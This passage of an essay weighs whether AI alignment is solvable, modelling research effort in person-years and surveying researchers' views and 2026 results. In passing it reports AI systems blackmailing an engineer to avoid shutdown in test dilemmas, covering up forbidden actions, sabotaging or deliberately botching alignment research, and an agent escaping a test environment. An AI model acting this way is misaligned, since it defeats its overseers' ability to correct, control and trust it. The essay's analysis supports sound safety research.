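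In 2023 Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic drew a diagram of how people's beliefs about the difficulty of alignment are distributed. He labelled the scale trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the Moon landing programme), P versus NP, and impossible. The curve for Anthropic peaked between steam engine and Apollo, with a second, smaller peak near impossible. That curve has roughly the shape of the mixture prior, with the smaller peak in place of the point mass.

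*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turned Olah's idea into a more detailed scale. Each level corresponds to the method that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the AI clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Training on people's ratings of the AI's behaviour |
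| 3 | Adding ratings from other AIs that follow written principles |
| 4 | Using AIs to help people supervise work they can't judge alone |
| 5 | Using AIs to research better supervision as well |
| 6 | Inspecting the AI's internal processes for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI generalises what it learns |
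| 9 | Replacing deep learning with a different kind of AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible in principle |

The probability of level 10 is q₀. The other levels rank methods rather than amounts of work, so we can't give each an equal share of the range between a and b. The essay notes large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. It also says that a higher level could need less work than a lower one.

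### How much work people have done

A rough estimate posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026 puts work on AI safety and alignment since 2001 at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. Its author asked AI models to start from Stephen McAleese's count of full-time safety researchers and allow for part-time, academic and independent work. They then added research on how language models learn, and combined the lowest and highest answers into one range. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 10,000 person-years.

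Claude and ChatGPT gave quite different estimates after starting from the same count and searching for other sources. Claude's ranges were about 4,500–12,000 and 5,300–8,700, while ChatGPT's were 9,000–23,000 and 12,000–26,000. The author could not find a clear reason for the difference. The total also includes safety work that may have little to do with aligning a superintelligence, and it doesn't measure how many distinct approaches people have tried.

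For comparison, the author made similar estimates for three of the labels on Olah's scale.

| Project | Estimated work (person-years) | State of the project after about 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Close to done, in the 1880s |
| Apollo and the rocketry that led to it | 3.5 million | Engineers were working from captured German V-2 rockets, around 1950 |
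| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in total | Not there yet |

P versus NP may need no more work than steam-engine safety, although Olah ranked it as harder than the Apollo program. Few people are able to work on it, and more funding can't easily produce the new idea it seems to need. The steam-engine comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people used dangerous engines for most of two centuries while others worked out how to make them safe.

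The author guessed that alignment would take more work than steam-engine safety but less than Apollo, unless it needs a new paradigm, and that researchers were 10% to 20% of the way there. If 10,000 person-years is 10% to 20% of the work, the total is 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. The running example spreads the probability over a much wider range. After 10,000 person-years without a solution, it gives a 9% chance that the problem needs at most 30,000 person-years in total, a 38% chance that it needs between 30,000 and 3.5 million, a 26% chance that it needs more than Apollo did, and a 27% chance that it is unsolvable.

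### Is alignment unsolvable, late or nearly done?

Some people think the results of alignment research so far suggest that the problem is unsolvable. They argue that after two decades, researchers have found more sub-problems and only partial solutions, and they compare this to inventors' repeated attempts to build perpetual motion machines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that controlling AGI is possible.

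Their best argument is that an AI system that maintains and modifies itself might need more control than is possible. A controller has to observe what is happening, model it, predict the effects of each action, compare those effects with what people need to survive, and correct any that go wrong. Each step has physical or mathematical limits, and such a system would affect the whole world in ways nobody could fully predict.

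The two decades add little to this argument. In the running example, it would take 3.2 million person-years of failure, not 10,000, to raise the probability of unsolvability from 20% to 50%. The lack of a proof that the problem is solvable is also weak evidence, because engineers rarely have such a proof before they succeed. A high q must therefore be justified mainly by the limits of control. Those limits are a serious objection to a guarantee that covers every later version of a system, but a much weaker objection to a system that performs a single task.

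Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic but does not think alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. Without it, in his view, they have limited time, and although they can learn from failures with weaker systems, they must get the first dangerous attempt right because a failure would kill everyone. Someone who agrees with him should have a low q₀ but still expect the solution to come too late.

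Nate Soares, also of MIRI, is pessimistic in large part because almost nobody works on the challenges he considers central. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he calls it "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from the technical problem being extraordinarily difficult. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 person-years in the running example dealt with the challenges he considers central. Then q would be 23% instead of 27%, and another person-year of relevant work would have a 1 in 15,000 chance of success instead of 1 in 127,000. So this kind of pessimism is a reason to do more research on those challenges.

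Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment methods, considers most current language models fairly well aligned. But he thinks the hard part is still to come, as the title of his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* suggests. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports his view that the crucial problem will be supervising systems smarter than people. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes the work so far as "on easy mode". If they are right, success with current models should lower q only slightly. Completing a part of a problem doesn't lower q at all if that part was already known to be possible.

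Others have become much more optimistic. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He expects current methods to be enough.

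Garriga-Alonso argues that language models learn a lot about human values from text people write. He also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because AI progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputes that we have little evidence about the hard part, arguing that the methods that produced today's AI could have led to ruthless optimisers and often didn't.

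Dalrymple's figure is not an estimate of q, since people might fail to solve a solvable problem in time, or survive without solving it. But it is a large update: at the midpoints of the two ranges, the odds of extinction fell by a factor of about 12. Hubinger and the optimists largely agree about how current models behave, but they disagree about how much can be inferred from that behaviour about systems far more capable than people.

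### Mixed evidence from 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic on how far alignment training carries over to new situations. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

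The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. Training directly on cases like those in the test had improved the test results but had not reduced misbehaviour in other audits. So some alignment training generalises, but a model can also score well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere.

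In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced that it was now giving priority to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Until then, it had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey wrote that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside. Some had also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team needed to find out why. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

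We can roughly calculate how much such results should move q. Suppose that training which generalises like Anthropic's had an 80% chance of appearing in a model like Sonnet 4 if a superintelligence can be aligned, and a 60% chance if it can't. The result then lowers the probability of unsolvability from 27% to 22%. If complete understanding of neural networks was an approach with a 10% chance of being valid, and researchers had exhausted it, the probability would rise to 24%. But researchers chose more urgent work instead of exhausting it, so the rise should be smaller.

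### What the three camps should expect

Suppose three people use the running example's range of 100 to 100 million person-years but start with q₀ values of 2%, 20% and 60%. All three accept that 10,000 person-years of work have not produced a solution. The range is only an illustration, because nobody has a good estimate of a or b for alignment.

| | q₀ = 2% | q₀ = 20% | q₀ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
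| Probability of unsolvability now | 3% | 27% | 69% |
| Chance that the next person-year brings a solution | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 127,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Chance that doubling total work brings a solution | 7.3% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Chance with ten times the total work | 24% | 18% | 8% |
| Chance with a thousand times the total work | 73% | 55% | 23% |
| Chance with unlimited work | 97% | 73% | 31% |

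The chance of success from another person-year differs only about threefold between the first and last columns, because it is proportional to 1 − q, which is 97% in one and 31% in the other. Uncertainty about past effort matters more. With q₀ at 20%, the chance is 1 in 49,000 if past effort is 3,600 person-years and 1 in 315,000 if it is 27,000, a more than sixfold difference.

By the stopping rule, the most pessimistic of the three should fund another person-year if a solution is worth at least 300,000 person-years, which is less than a tenth of the estimated work on Apollo. So all three can support more research even though they disagree about whether it will succeed.

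This assumes that the research does no harm. As *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* notes, many alignment methods also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. If such a method is not enough for more capable systems, it may also make them look safe when they aren't.

Suppose that someone will build a superintelligence when total alignment work reaches 100,000 person-years, whether or not alignment is solved. The chances of a solution in time are then 24%, 18% and 8%. With this deadline, even the person with the lowest q₀, who is 97% sure that the problem is solvable, should expect no solution in time.

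McAleese found that the number of researchers was growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, total effort would reach 25,000 person-years in five years and 100,000 in about thirteen. If growth rose to 50% a year, total effort would reach about 40,000 person-years in five years. For someone with a q₀ of 20%, the faster growth would raise the five-year chance of success from 7% to 11%.

### AI as a source of labour

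Increasing total work a thousandfold would take about 10 million more person-years, which only AI systems could plausibly supply within a few decades. They already do much of the research at the leading AI companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These figures cover AI research in general, and alignment research may be harder to hand over to AI systems.

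One limit on how much AI can speed up research is that people have to check the results. At 20% annual growth, the field would add about 9,000 person-years of work in the next three and a half years, and that work would have a 5% chance of success if q₀ is 20%. Suppose AI could instantly do nine tenths of each project, leaving people to do the rest, such as deciding what to test and checking the answer. The same people could then complete 90,000 person-years' worth of research, and the chance of success would rise to 18%. If people had to do only a thousandth of each project, it would rise to 54%.

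Alignment researchers have no equivalent of a computer-checked proof when they evaluate a method for controlling systems smarter than themselves. The AI doing the research may also be misaligned. In experiments, misaligned models have sabotaged alignment research or deliberately done it badly, so people may need to check this work more carefully than other research.

AI labour may also bring the deadline closer. If it doubles the speed of both alignment research and the development of more capable AI, the amount of alignment research done by the time superintelligence arrives stays the same. The extra labour helps only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities development.

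Even perfect AI researchers could not raise the chance of success above the figures in the last row of the table. If q is 69%, that chance can't be higher than 31%, however many of them there are. If 10 million person-years of varied work failed even with their help, q would rise to 11%, 60% and 90% for the three starting values.

### Slowing development instead

Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to find a solution and avoids the harm of building a system that nobody can align. The relative size of these two benefits depends on q.

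Suppose a delay let total alignment work reach 1 million person-years before the deadline instead of 100,000. The chance of a solution in time would rise from 24% to 49% with q₀ at 2%, from 18% to 36% with q₀ at 20%, and from 8% to 15% with q₀ at 60%. So the extra research time is worth most to someone who thinks the problem is solvable. Someone with a high q expects most of that research to fail, and needs a halt that lasts for as long as there is no solution. For that person, work on making such a halt possible may be a better use of money than alignment research, because a halt would help whether or not a solution exists.

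A high q is also a reason to distrust apparent solutions. Suppose a company proposes a method that has an even chance of working if alignment is solvable, and the method passes a test that all working methods and one in ten flawed methods pass. The chance that it works is now 90% for someone whose q was 3%, 85% if their q was 27%, and 65% if it was 69%. The threshold model assumes that people recognise a solution when they reach it, but they could build a superintelligence because they wrongly believe they have solved alignment.

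The three camps disagree most about research into whether alignment is solvable. If a project has a 10% chance of finding an impossibility proof when alignment is impossible, its overall chance of finding one is 0.3% according to the first camp, 2.7% according to the second and 6.9% according to the third. The highest estimate is 23 times the lowest, compared with three times for ordinary alignment research.

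Such a project would have to define "control", "general AI" and "safe" precisely, then look for a contradiction between them. A proof would be worth much more if it applied to the systems companies plan to build than if it only ruled out a permanent guarantee. Experiments can help too. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* recommends robust tests of the most advanced systems in hard scenarios, because clear evidence that alignment methods fail could persuade people to stop. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* also plans for scenarios from easy to extremely hard.

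In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal doesn't require anyone to agree on q. Before passing each threshold, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* explains (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If alignment is possible only up to some level of capability, and the required evidence is reliable, the limits would stop loosening there.

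OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They also warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. So they require control as well as alignment, which can only raise q₀.

The proposal leaves out much of what it would need to work. Constantin points out that the statement includes no first limit, no one to check that companies comply, and no consequence for those that don't. To measure capability, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent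 escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that agreements between the leading developers would only postpone the deadline. Chips are widespread and algorithms keep improving, so weaker groups would eventually be able to build dangerous AI too. He thought the world could remove the deadline only by completely stopping progress in both hardware and software. A limited delay is still valuable if q is low and researchers use the time well, but if q is high, it mostly postpones the same danger.

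### Is alignment one pass-or-fail problem?

All these calculations treat alignment as a single problem that people either solve or don't, but many researchers think of it as a risk they can reduce by degrees. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Transformer reports that he thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Safety in aviation and nuclear power also came from many layers of precautions rather than one discovery.

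A pass mark can hide the value of such work. Suppose research could reduce the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10% but no further. The problem is solvable if we accept a 15% risk but unsolvable if we require one below 5%, even though the research would remove two-thirds of the risk in either case. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thinks safe AI is possible, sets a far stricter standard. He thinks companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. For people who reject a single pass mark, the closest equivalent to an unsolvable problem is a level of risk that no amount of work can get below.

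Alignment may also be a series of problems, because each new generation of AI could need new methods. If each of ten generations independently has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one failure. Leike argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. If they can notice and repair each failure, the failures are setbacks, but if the first one is fatal, as Yudkowsky fears, the chance of a catastrophe is 40%.
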